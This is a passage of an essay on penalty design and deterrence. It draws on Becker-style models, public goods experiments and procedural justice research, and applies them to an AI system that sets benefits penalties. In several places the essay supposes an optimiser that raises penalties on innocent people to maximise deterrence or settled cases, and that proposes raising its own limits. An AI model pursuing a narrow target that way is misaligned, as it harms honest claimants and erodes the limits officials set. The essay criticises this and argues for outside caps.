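| 0.1 | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | $22,222 | $111 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | $2,500 | $1,250 |

In the first row, the detector catches half of the cheats and wrongly flags one honest claimant in twenty. In the second, it catches only a tenth of the cheats, so the penalty has to be nine times as large. Even if that penalty makes all 1,000 claimants obey, the office still penalises about 50 innocent people, who together lose $1 million.

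An honest claimant in the second row expects to lose as much as a cheat would gain. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken penalties discourage worthwhile activities, which here means that some people entitled to the benefit will stop claiming it. A system that counts only violations would treat this as an improvement.

The third row applies Becker's economy to an imperfect detector. The office makes a tenth as many checks as in the first row, so both probabilities fall tenfold. The average loss to the innocent stays at $111, because it depends only on the ratio of *p*₁ to *p*₀, but the harm now falls on fewer people, with one honest claimant in 200 losing $22,222. A detector that is worse at telling guilty from innocent increases the total harm. An innocent person expects to lose a ninth of *b* when a guilty person is ten times as likely to be penalised, and all of *b* when the guilty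 person is only twice as likely.

An optimiser has some reason to avoid false positives. Raising *p*₀ weakens deterrence exactly as much as lowering *p*₁ does, because people who expect a penalty whether or not they take the money may as well take it. But increasing *s* makes up for either kind of error and, unlike improving the detector, requires no extra resources. So poor detection pushes the system towards harsh penalties, and the more people those penalties deter, the larger the share of penalties that falls on innocent people.

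Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the inequality on 192 students in Milan. In the basic version, a student with €10 could steal another €10 from a partner and risk a €10 fine. When the fines were free of error, 29.2% stole. That rose to 81.3% when half of the thieves escaped, and to 86.5% when every thief was fined but so were half of the students who hadn't stolen. In a second study, in which each student decided only once, the same two kinds of error led 75.0% and 91.7% to steal. Wrongful fines thus weakened deterrence at least as much as escapes did. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to ordinary risk aversion, since it disappeared once they adjusted the students' starting money to equalise the stakes. Because the fine only equalled the gain, any error made theft profitable on average. The experiment therefore supports the direction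 of the model's prediction, but it doesn't show how large a penalty an office would need to restore obedience.

### Certainty and severity

Becker's method of saving on enforcement works only if a rare, heavy penalty deters people at least as well as a frequent, light one. Experimenters have tested this by varying the likelihood and severity of a penalty while holding the expected penalty fixed.

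*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2009) reports one test in which 139 Australian students made 30 decisions about whether to pay to comply with a regulation or risk an inspection and a fine. Severity deterred them more than certainty did. Where complying cost more than the expected fine, raising the chance of inspection by one percentage point, while cutting the fine to keep the expected fine the same, lowered the probability of compliance by almost one percentage point. The theory predicts this for people who dislike risk, as 83% of these students did in a separate lottery task.

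Studies of actual crime mostly find the opposite, that certainty matters more than severity. Friesen notes that crime data are hard to interpret, because researchers have to estimate the chance of capture and don't know how many offences took place. The people studied also differ. Friesen cites an experiment by Block and Gerety in which students responded more to the size of the fine and prisoners more to the chance of detection. Neither group is obviously comparable to benefit claimants, who may be unable to pay the rent if they lose a fifth of a month's income.

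*Deterrence or Punishment?* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, which compared three schemes with the same expected punishment in a repeated public goods game. All three raised cooperation, but a medium chance of a medium fine raised it most, and the threat of a fine had more effect than the fines themselves. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) describe the experimental results on certainty and severity as mixed, which seems right. An optimiser that treats certainty and severity as interchangeable relies on an assumption that most of these studies contradict, though they disagree about which mix of the two deters most.

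Outside the laboratory, people seldom know their chance of being caught, so they might try to infer it from the penalty. A heavy fine could mean that the authority takes the offence seriously and is watching closely, or that it is making up for a lack of monitoring. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested this with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take money meant for the German Red Cross. That member knew the fine but not the chance of detection, which another member had chosen. When asked to guess that chance for each possible fine, 34% expected more detection with heavier fines and 33% expected less. The other guesses showed no relation or no clear pattern, and the average guess barely changed with the fine. When a participant rather than the computer had set the fine, heavier fines did come with more monitoring. Heavier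 fines also reduced taking, but not by making detection seem more likely.

Claimants therefore act on the *p*₁ and *p*₀ they believe in. Suppose the office catches half of all cheats, but claimants think it catches a tenth. A system that can change only the penalty would raise it from $2,222 to $20,000. The office could instead publish its detection rate, which costs little and takes nothing from anyone. Whether the system can choose this option depends on what the manager has allowed it to change.

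### What the objective leaves out

Becker counts fines as nearly costless to society, because the public gains what the offender loses. By the same accounting, a $20,000 fine on an innocent person is nearly costless too. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) show that once punishment itself has a cost, wrongful convictions are worse for society than wrongful acquittals. The budget of an office that keeps the fines it collects can be even more misleading than Becker's accounting, because fines on innocent people count as income.

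Stigler noticed a similar fault in human agencies, which do not fully count the costs they impose on the people they regulate. He thought that the state should in principle repay the defence costs of people acquitted in court. Agencies also tended to justify their budgets by how much they did. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, could report that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases over the labelling of furs and textiles, but it had no measure of how much enforcement was worthwhile. An AI system told to maximise settled cases would pursue the same bad target more intensively.

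The schedule doesn't include the cost of stigma. If a record of fraud costs a claimant $5,000 in lost work, a $2,222 penalty costs them $7,222 in total, more than three times the amount needed for deterrence. The expected loss of an innocent claimant rises from $111 to $361.

The formula also doesn't account for what people can pay. Someone who has only $3,000 can't lose $20,000, so with the second row's detector the threat deters them only from gains of up to $150. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, the state should fine people as much as their wealth allows before it uses prison. A benefits office can't imprison people, but it can suspend their claims, so by the same reasoning the most damaging kinds of sanction would be reserved for those with the least money.

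Good-faith mistakes fit the model worst. The claimant who misread the deadline wasn't weighing a gain against a risk, so a larger penalty could not have changed their decision. It might make claimants in general more careful, but past some point they will protect themselves by reporting every $10 birthday present. Lando reports a related criticism, that severe sanctions may fall on innocent defendants when the law defines an offence vaguely. In the model, a vague rule is represented by a high *p*₀. Rewriting the rule would lower *p*₀, but a system that controls only the penalty will raise the penalty instead.

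Finally, the model assumes that everyone obeys for money. In Rizzolli and Stanca's experiment, when half of the thieves escaped, a student who stole ended with €20 or €10, and one who didn't ended with €10. Stealing could not leave the thief worse off, yet nearly a fifth of students declined. An optimiser that assumes self-interest gives this goodwill no value, so it has no reason to protect it. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair, who concluded that threatening a sanction may crowd out law-abiding behaviour. People may also cooperate less when they resent a penalty as unjust. In a laboratory game described in NZAE's *Information quality, punishments and income inequality*, contributions fell when players punished one another on unreliable information.

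In principle, all of these costs belong in the objective, and economists know how to include them. Polinsky and Shavell do this for fairness, showing that if people think a very high penalty for a minor act is unfair, the best penalty is no longer the maximum. In practice, somebody has to decide how many dollars of deterrence a claimant's humiliation is worth, and an optimiser will rely most on sanctions whose costs they have set too low.

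### A ceiling from outside

It is safer to give the system a maximum penalty that it may not exceed for the sake of deterrence. Retributivists would base the maximum on what the wrong deserves. If the benefits office sets it at $2,500, the penalty can deter cheating for a $1,000 gain only if *p*₁ exceeds *p*₀ by at least 0.4. The detector in the second row of the table falls far short of that. The office then has to buy a better detector, make hiding income less profitable or accept some cheating. Polinsky and Shavell warn that a cap does not always justify spending more on detection, because catching each extra offender deters less when the penalty is small.

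A cap on the penalty does not by itself protect honest claimants, as the last row of the table shows. The system could keep to the $2,500 limit and still deter cheating by lowering its standard of evidence until it flagged 90% of cheats and half of all honest claimants. Each honest claimant would then expect to lose $1,250, more than under the $20,000 penalty. Stigler observed that an agency could easily catch most guilty people if nobody limited how many innocent people it charged and convicted.

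The office therefore needs a second limit, on false positives. If the penalty may not exceed $2,500 and the detector may wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest claimants, an honest claimant's expected loss in fines is at most $125. Officials have to choose both limits on grounds other than deterrence. If they let the system revise the limits to increase deterrence, it will propose raising them whenever detection is poor, which is when honest claimants most need the protection.

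## Experiments on people punishing people

The deterrence model assumes that the punisher is an authority that wants only to deter. For more than 25 years, economists have studied public goods experiments in which people do the punishing, often with their own money at stake. They have found that people punish for several reasons. Those who are punished respond to these reasons as well as to the size of the penalty.

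### Strangers who pay to punish

Fehr and Gächter reported the best-known experiment in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). Groups played six rounds of a public goods game without punishment, then six with costly punishment. Contributions fell during the first six rounds. Once punishment became possible, they quickly rose to almost 100%, according to a review by the mathematician Karl Sigmund (2007).

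The same thing happened when players joined a new group every round and knew they would never meet anyone twice. A punisher who taught a free rider to contribute gained nothing from it, because the extra contributions went to other people. Fehr and Gächter therefore called the punishment altruistic.

Players mostly punished low contributors. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* reports that the further someone's contribution falls below the group's average, the more the others usually take from them, and that the people who contribute most usually punish most. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* notes that they do this even when nobody else can immediately see it, so a wish to look good is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

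Two other explanations are anger at the free rider and a dislike of unequal earnings. They are hard to separate because free riders usually end up richer than contributors. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, tried to separate them in a single-round game with 320 participants in Nice. In some groups, a tax evened out earnings before anyone could punish. If people punish to equalise earnings, they should have punished less after the tax, but the difference was not significant. Participants who showed a stronger dislike of inequality in a separate task did not punish free riders more either.

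The researchers found one exception, but only in an exploratory analysis. When players started with very unequal sums and paid no tax, the richer ones received more punishment. If this result holds up, an AI system that learned penalties from records of how people punish one another could learn to penalise people for being rich.

### When punishment pays for itself

Punishment can leave a group poorer even when it raises contributions, because punishing costs tokens (16 in the earlier example). If the free rider then contributes all 20 tokens every round, the group gains 12 tokens a round and recovers its loss by the second round. If the free rider contributes only once, the group never recovers it.

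So punishment should do better in longer games. The economists Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton confirmed this in 2008 by comparing games of 10 and 50 rounds. Groups earned less with punishment than without it over 10 rounds, but more over 50, because the threat of punishment kept contributions high and players seldom had to carry it out.

In the same year, Anna Dreber and colleagues published "Winners don't punish", an experiment in which pairs of players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, defect or pay to punish. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned most tended to punish least. Punishing may not have caused the lower earnings of those who punished more, because someone with an uncooperative partner has more reason to punish and less chance to earn.

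For years, each side in this dispute cited experiments that differed in many ways at once. A 50-round game, for example, might also have had smaller groups or cheaper punishment than the game it was compared with.

### 360 versions of one game

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game together. *Science* published the study in April 2026. The features included the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the return on each contributed token, whether players could chat, and how much punishment cost the punisher and took from the punished player. The researchers sampled 360 conditions in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. The experiments ran online with 7,100 participants.

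To compare such different games, the researchers put each group's earnings on a common scale:

welfare = (group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

A group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes or rewards anyone. In the earlier four-player example, those scores correspond to group earnings of 80 and 128 tokens. The group with one free rider earned 116 tokens, for a score of 0.75. After one contributor punished the free rider, the group had 100 tokens and a score of 0.42.

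The first of the study's two waves covered 320 conditions, with one group in almost all of them. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but it lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63. The second wave covered 40 new conditions, with 8 to 12 groups in each. Contributions rose from 74% to 82% and welfare fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though the drop in welfare was just short of statistical significance.

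The effects of punishment varied widely around the averages. In one cluster of similar games from the first wave, punishment cut welfare from 0.78 to 0.44, a loss of 44%, and in another it raised welfare from 0.56 to 0.80, a gain of 43%. In the second wave, which measured each setting more precisely, the worst result was again a 44% loss, but the best was only a 29% gain. Even this range is probably exaggerated. The researchers estimate that real differences between settings account for a little over a third of the variation in the second wave's results and chance accounts for the rest, and the most extreme of 20 results are usually due partly to chance. It still seems safe to conclude that punishment helps in some settings and does serious damage in others.

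To find the features that best predicted the outcome, the researchers then shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse their statistical model's predictions became.

| Feature | Rise in prediction error when shuffled | Effect on how well punishment works |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Helps consistently |
| Contributing is the default (opt-out) | 18% | Helps if players can give part of their tokens, harms if they must give all or nothing |
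| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help only if players can chat |
| Players can also reward each other | 4.6% | Helps consistently |
| How much punishment takes away for its cost | About zero | None that the model could use |

Chat mattered more than three times as much as any other factor in the study. The study can't establish why, but Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who talk can agree on what everyone should contribute and avoid having everyone punish the same person. More rounds did not help groups without chat, which complicates the argument for long games. But no game ran for more than 30 rounds, so a benefit that takes 50 rounds to build up could still exist without chat.

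The last row is the most surprising, because economists have studied the cost and severity of punishment extensively. The researchers warn that their model may have missed a real effect. If the result is right, when a manager asks an AI system how large a penalty should be, the answer matters less than whether people can discuss the rule.

### Advice on when to punish

Alsobay and colleagues also tested whether anyone could predict how much a group would earn with punishment in a new game, given the game's features and what groups earned without punishment. A manager considering penalties has to make the same kind of estimate. The researchers fitted their model to the first wave and tested it on the 20 new games of the second. The model was a fairly simple linear regression that includes every pair of features and shrinks the weaker effects towards zero.

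On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the first wave's average and 1 is perfect, the model's predictions scored 0.53. The average forecast of 53 experts scored 0.02, and that of 500 laypeople scored 0.05. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model. But most of the experts were general social scientists, and the researchers had recruited only six of them because they had written papers on such games. Because there were only 20 games to predict, the margin of error on the model's lead over the experts' average also narrowly includes zero.

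This is good evidence that a machine can give useful advice on whether to allow punishment, and that experienced people may be poor judges of that advice. An official who rejects a model's forecast because it feels wrong could easily make the decision worse. But the model deserved trust because the researchers had run hundreds of comparable experiments and then checked its predictions against new ones. A chatbot's opinion about late reports has not been tested this way. Much of the text about punishment that an LLM is trained on was presumably written by experts like those in the study, whose average forecast was hardly better than guessing the same value every time.

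The model predicted only a group's total earnings. It would rate a punishment as beneficial if it made a group 10% richer, even if one blameless member paid for all of it, so its forecasts can't replace limits on penalties and false positives. It also left nearly half of the variation unexplained. Forecasts of this quality could reasonably persuade an office to test or drop a penalty, but they would be a weak reason to let a system introduce penalties by itself.

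### Punishing the generous

All of those participants came from two online platforms, and the researchers deliberately left aside differences between populations, which can be very large. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The stakes and the price of punishment were the same as in the earlier example.

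In every city, some players punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. This was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in some other places players punished high contributors as harshly as free riders. The three cities at the bottom of this table had the most antisocial punishment.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
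|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat contributed twice as much as students in Melbourne when punishment was unavailable, but less when it was available. So the Muscat students were willing to cooperate, and the reversal came mostly from how people used punishment and responded to it. Across the 16 cities, contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Punishment clearly or probably raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

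The deterrence formula helps explain this, since every penalty on a contributor weakens the deterrent. A player in Athens who lost tokens for contributing too little could expect to lose them for contributing more as well. Herrmann and colleagues found that punished low contributors raised their contributions least in the cities where antisocial punishment was most common.

They then compared punishment with each country's civic norms and rule of law. They measured civic norms by how strongly people in an international survey condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and the rule of law by an index covering the quality of police, courts and contract enforcement. Students from countries with stronger civic norms punished free riders harder and high contributors less. Students from countries with a stronger rule of law also punished high contributors less, but the index had no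 significant link with how harshly they punished free riders.

These are correlations between countries that differ in many other ways, and most of the countries are represented by one group of students in one city. In a commentary, the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China doesn't fit, because it scores poorly on political rights and had little antisocial punishment. A safer conclusion is that an office can't assume a penalty that worked in one place will work in another. That matters for an AI system that gives every customer similar advice about penalties, since most of the earlier research came from the United States and western Europe, where punishment had always raised cooperation in comparable games.

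Revenge is the best-supported explanation for why some players paid to punish generous ones. Players never learned who had punished them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors, who do most of the punishing. Players who had lost more tokens to punishment in one round punished high contributors more in the next. This effect was strong in seven cities and weaker or absent in the others.

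Some low contributors may also resent high contributors for making them look bad. Other players may want to come out ahead of everyone, or to make everyone behave alike. A few might mean well and hope to push someone who already gives 12 tokens into giving 20. The experiment doesn't show how common each motive was. All of them could affect a real system that relies on reports from colleagues or neighbours, because someone may report a breach to take revenge on a person who once reported them. Software that turns such reports into penalties would carry out that revenge even though it has no such motive itself.

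### Retaliation and first penalties

In these games, people who wanted revenge had to guess who had punished them. When people can strike back directly, punishment does even less good. Herrmann and colleagues cite a 2008 article on such revenge by the economist Nikos Nikiforakis. Kamei and Tabero (2025) write in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* that it is well known that punishment often fails to raise groups' earnings when people can retaliate. They found the same in their own experiment, whether individuals or teams made the decisions.

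Feuds also change why people punish. In *I Dare You to Punish Me*, players could punish in several steps after each round of contributions. In the first step, they punished those who had contributed nothing. In later steps, a player's contribution no longer predicted how much punishment they got, and earlier provocations mattered more. A record of all the penalties in such a game would be a poor guide to who had broken the group's norms, though the first-step penalties alone might be a fairly good one.

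The size of the first penalty matters too. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied groups over a longer period and found that heavy punishment of low contributors in the first round often provoked immediate retaliation, after which the group did badly. Groups that never punished free riding also did badly, because free riding spread. Successful groups punished cautiously, and the people they punished did not retaliate.

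That supports the first step in the benefits office's schedule, a warning, although claimants can't fine the office in return. They can still retaliate by flooding it with appeals or by telling it no more than they must. Groups that already get on well may also be more cautious about punishing, so it is hard to know how much of their success the caution caused.

### One punisher for everyone

Giving one person the power to punish avoids much of the trouble that arises when everyone can punish. Several people don't punish the same free rider, the punisher can't leave the job to others, and the punisher has less to fear from revenge. An AI system that sets or applies penalties would be a central punisher, so how people behave in that role is relevant.

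In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) gave one randomly chosen member of each four-person group the sole power to punish for all 30 rounds. Punishing cost this player nothing, and nobody could punish them. More than 80% of these punishers at least once penalised someone who had contributed more than they had. They tended to contribute too little while penalising others.

Some punishers had just enough power to cancel the gain from free riding, while others could take everything a player had earned. The stronger punishers abused their power more as the game went on. In some groups, everyone could see what the punisher contributed. This substantially reduced abuse by the stronger punishers but made no real difference with the weaker ones. The players could not remove the punisher or retaliate, so visibility must have worked through something like shame.

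An AI system that holds no tokens has an advantage over the punishers in this experiment because it has nothing to gain by exempting itself. But the organisation that runs the system can still exempt itself. For example, a benefits office might penalise people for reporting late but face no penalty for answering their letters late. An AI system also feels no shame, so publishing its record will restrain it only if the people in charge feel ashamed of that record.

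A rule can also limit whom the punisher may penalise. *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law* (Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher, 2023) tested such a rule with 244 students in Argentina. In each group, three citizens could contribute to a common pool and a fourth player, the official, could punish them. In half of the groups, the official could take no more than a citizen had withheld from the pool, so those who contributed everything were safe. In the rest, the official could take as much as a citizen had earned in that round's game. The study also varied whether citizens could offer the official a bribe of 5 points, which, if accepted, protected them from punishment in that round.

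Contributions were similar in three of the four combinations but almost 40% lower in the fourth, where citizens could bribe the official and the rules didn't protect contributors. High contributors there who offered no bribe lost about 4.5 points a round, roughly four more than those who offered one. Because contributing was no longer enough to protect them, many bribed the official instead.

Under the rule, low contributors still bribed officials not to punish them, but people who paid no bribes contributed more than people in groups without bribery, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out. Where bribery was impossible, protecting contributors made no significant difference. So the protection is best understood as a safeguard against a punisher who has a reason to misuse power.

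The official could leave full contributors alone without weakening deterrence. A citizen gained 0.61 points by withholding a point, since a contributed point returned 0.39 to its owner. The official could take the whole withheld point, which was more than enough to make withholding unprofitable.

The equivalent rule for an AI system would ban it from proposing a penalty for anyone who has complied, and would cap every penalty at a fixed multiple of what the person withheld or concealed. Software can enforce the cap exactly, but the ban depends on knowing who complied. The official in the experiment always knew this, whereas a benefits office that has lost a claimant's form does not.

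### Punishers who profit

People with the power to punish can profit from it through bonuses as well as bribes. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) tested bonuses in a simpler game. One player received $20 and chose whether to keep it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player, whom the choice did not affect, could then take $5 or $10 from the first. Some of these punishers earned a bonus each time they punished, and the first player knew whether their punisher would earn one.

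In the first experiment, with 950 participants, people shared significantly less when they faced a paid punisher than when there was no punisher. Unpaid punishers made no difference. A second experiment, with 668 participants over 12 rounds, recorded what the punishers did.

| | Punished when the first player kept everything | Punished when the first player shared equally | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
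| Unpaid punishers | 51% | 8% | 43 points |
| Paid punishers | 72% | 23% | 49 points |

The gap was slightly wider with paid punishers, so by the deterrence formula people should have shared at least as often with them. They shared much less, starting in the first round with a paid punisher, before any paid punisher had punished them. The bonus was only 5 cents, and the players didn't know its size.

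Alam and Rai think that people normally learn from punishment what others regard as wrong, and that a bonus for punishing interferes with this, because someone who is paid to punish might do it whatever you did. To remove any real basis for this suspicion, their third experiment used a program that punished 994 participants every time they kept the money and never when they shared. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but people who believed their punisher was earning a bonus still shared less, and the difference did not shrink.

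Announcing a rule worked much better in a fourth experiment, with 1,011 participants. Some players were told that the punisher could take money only from people who kept everything. This increased sharing overall, and did so most when the punisher was paid. Like the Argentine experiment, this result supports telling people in advance that they can't lose anything by complying. A benefits office could publish such a guarantee and repay double whatever it wrongly takes.

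People don't seem to see the danger of paid punishers. Alam and Rai told 399 participants in the second player's position to aim for the highest earnings and let them choose their conditions. 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Those who chose paid and severe punishers lost about 20% of what they would have earned with no punisher. So the popularity of a penalty scheme is weak evidence that it works.

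An AI system has no financial motive of its own, but the organisation that owns it may keep the fines, and the company that sells it may charge a share of what it recovers. A welfare agency with a savings target has a similar incentive. It is unknown whether people react to an organisation's profit as they did to an individual's 5 cents, but there is little reason to expect them to be more trusting. The simplest precaution is to pay a flat rate for the system and send the fines to another organisation.

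### From tokens to rent

Random assignment lets these experiments identify causes better than most research on real penalties. When contributions collapse only in the groups where officials can take bribes and punish anyone, the rules caused the collapse. But the players risk very little. The students in Argentina earned about $5 for nearly two hours, and no punishment could push them into debt. The most anyone in Alam and Rai's games could lose was $10 of the $20 the researchers had just given them. Public goods games have no equivalent of the lasting effects of a real penalty. A claimant who loses a fifth of a month's income may miss the rent, borrow at high interest and be worse off a year later.

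The players also have no past or future together. They are anonymous and go home after an hour or two, so a penalty doesn't follow them to their next job. The records are perfect, and the experimenters usually impose the rules, while members of a real group might vote on them. The students who take part may also be unusual. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a cooperation experiment with representative samples from 125 countries. About two-thirds of the 101,123 participants chose to cooperate, but the game can't show how they would punish others.

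Some findings should hold at larger stakes better than others. If losing a few tokens for contributing discourages people from contributing, losing $200 for reporting income on time will probably discourage honest reporting at least as much. The finding that a bonus makes people suspicious of punishers also doesn't obviously depend on small sums. But the size of an effect in tokens can't be used to decide whether a benefit cut should be 5% or 20%. These experiments are of almost no use for judging prison, because prison removes people from the group whose cooperation the games measure.

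Almaatouq, one of the researchers behind the largest study, warns of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings" in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), a press release about the *Science* article. He advises policymakers to run experiments in their own setting. A benefits office could do so without fining anybody. It could randomly assign claimants to get a reminder on day seven, a phone number where they can ask what counts as income, or no change. If late reports fell by half in the first two groups, the office would have much less need for a schedule of cuts.

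## Fair process and a say in the rules

In the study of 360 public goods games, whether players could talk mattered far more than how much a penalty took from them. Psychologists who study courts and police have similarly argued since the 1970s that people's willingness to accept a penalty depends heavily on procedural justice, which is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. If they are right, the benefits office should think as hard about how it decides on a 5% cut as about the size of the cut.

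### Control over the evidence

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started this line of research with a 1975 book and a 1978 article on legal disputes. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that their work centres on the distinction between decision control, the power to determine the outcome of a dispute, and process control, the power to develop and select the information on which the outcome will depend. In the inquisitorial courts of continental Europe, as Thibaut and Walker described them, the judge has both. In the adversarial courts of England and the United States, the judge decides, but the parties investigate the facts and choose what to present.

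People in Thibaut and Walker's studies generally preferred the adversarial procedure even when the outcome was the same, so they cared about more than their chance of winning. The chance to speak may be enough to make a procedure seem fair, even to people who don't use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted whether participants thought a procedure was fair, but actually speaking did not. Similarly, claimants may think better of a benefits office that has a helpline, even if they never call it.

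The preference for adversarial procedures isn't universal. Sevier cites a study by Anderson and Otto in which Americans thought the adversarial system fairer and Dutch participants thought the inquisitorial one fairer. Perhaps people find familiar procedures fairer. If so, their first reaction to an unfamiliar procedure is a poor guide to how they will see it in ten years.

Giving the parties control over the evidence can keep unfavourable facts from the court. Lind, Thibaut and Walker asked participants to gather facts for a court, either as one side's advocate or as a neutral investigator. The advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while the investigators passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly equal proportion. But the inquisitorial procedure showed a weakness in another of the group's experiments, where the outcomes of similar earlier cases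 influenced decision makers who used it but not those who heard from two opposing sides.

That second result is relevant to AI systems that learn from past cases, because they judge a claimant partly by what happened to other people with similar records. The inquisitorial decision makers made the same error. The claimant's own account can correct it, so a hearing may improve the decision as well as the claimant's opinion of the office.

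Thibaut and Walker thought that the inquisitorial procedure suited disputes about truth, such as scientific ones, and that the adversarial procedure suited every legal case, because one side's gain is the other's loss. In three experiments, Sevier found that the public sees some legal questions as mainly about truth. Participants saw a murder case that turned on who did it this way, and also the part of a trial that establishes liability. They saw the part that sets the punishment as mainly about a just allocation. They were more willing to accept a tribunal whose procedure matched the type of question. By analogy, benefits claimants might accept software that checks when a form arrived, but want a hearing about what penalty the delay deserves. Sevier's participants were judging courts, though, and may feel differently about a benefits office.

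### From fair treatment to obedience

The psychologist Tom Tyler turned this work on disputes into a theory of why people obey the law. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, describe four things people look for in an authority: voice (a chance to give their side), neutrality, respectful treatment and trustworthy motives. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* applies them to a ranger who finds someone committing a minor offence in a protected area. A fair ranger lets the person explain, applies the same rules to everyone, gives the reasoning openly, stays polite and makes clear that the purpose is honourable.

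According to the theory, such treatment builds legitimacy, which leads people to obey voluntarily, even when nobody is watching. That would be valuable wherever violations often go undetected. CPHLR's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023) gives the example of mask wearing in a pandemic, which no government can monitor closely enough to enforce by threats. A benefits office that catches one hidden job in ten also depends mostly on people who report their income without being made to.

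The main evidence comes from surveys. In a random sample of Chicago residents, people who thought punishment likely obeyed the law more, but their view of the authorities' legitimacy had a stronger influence. Tyler and Jackson found the same in a national sample in 2014, and legitimacy mattered even more for cooperation, such as reporting crimes. The same may be true of taxpayers. *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2015) summarises a study in which moral and social norms were the main influence on whether people complied with tax law. The perceived risk of a sanction had only a small, counterproductive effect.

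Good results don't seem to earn an authority much trust. Tyler and colleagues report that violent crime in the United States fell by 48% after 1993, yet the share of Americans with high confidence in the police was 52% in 1993 and 53% in 2014. Among Black Americans, that share fell from 34% in 1994 to 31% in 2014. An AI system that halved the number of late reports might do just as little for trust in the benefits office.

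The four elements may not matter equally everywhere. *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors*, a study from Guangzhou, cites earlier Chinese research in which legitimacy was most closely tied to the lawfulness of police conduct, followed by fair outcomes and then fair procedure.

Surveys also can't easily separate cause from effect. Someone brought up to respect the law will probably break it less and think better of the police, even if no officer has ever treated them well or badly. Someone who has just paid a fine may remember the officer as rude because of the fine.

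### Trials with police officers

The experiment in *'I can see that it's bad for them'* compared how about 300 people reacted to police officers who treated somebody else fairly or unfairly. Those who saw fair treatment rated the police higher for trust (3.70 against 3.01) and legitimacy (3.28 against 2.80). So seeing fair treatment affects opinions of the police, at least for a few minutes, but the ratings don't show whether it affects obedience.

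*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports the most ambitious field trial, which took place in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The researchers paired 28 officers by background and experience and randomly picked one from each pair for a 40-hour course on voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. The other officer got half a day on ordinary tactics. The researchers also chose 40 high-crime streets in each city and randomly assigned half of them to the officers who took the course. The officers then patrolled their streets for nine months.

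Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts. The trained officers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher for fair treatment, a small to moderate effect, and 0.51 lower for disrespect. They also made far fewer arrests. Weisburd and colleagues found that crime incidents on their streets fell by 14% relative to the other streets, and that residents there were less likely to say the police harassed people or used unnecessary force.

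But residents of the two groups of streets did not differ significantly in how legitimate they thought the police were, or even in how fair they thought police procedures were. So the trial supports the first and last steps of Tyler's theory, but not the step meant to connect them. Crime may have fallen for some other reason, or the surveys may have missed a real change in attitudes. The project's officers provided only about half of the policing on their streets, and in Houston the pandemic forced the researchers to do the final survey by telephone, which reached just 109 people.

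*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a review of 28 studies of police training that included at least one element of procedural justice. In the pooled results of eight evaluations, the odds that people complied or cooperated were 1.62 times as high with the training. If half would have complied or cooperated without it, about 62% would with it. The estimate for legitimacy was nearly as large (1.58) but not statistically significant.

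The criminologists Cody Telep, who also worked on the three-city trial, and Daniel Nagin have long doubted that fair treatment makes people more law-abiding. In 2017 they argued that the evidence showed correlation but not causation. Tyler replied that the policing studies, together with experiments in other settings, were enough to justify reform. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, answer that their objection goes beyond the lack of a randomised trial. They mainly argue that people form their view of the law over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood and history, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change it. They also doubt that fair treatment would do much to prevent theft or assault, because people already accept the laws against them.

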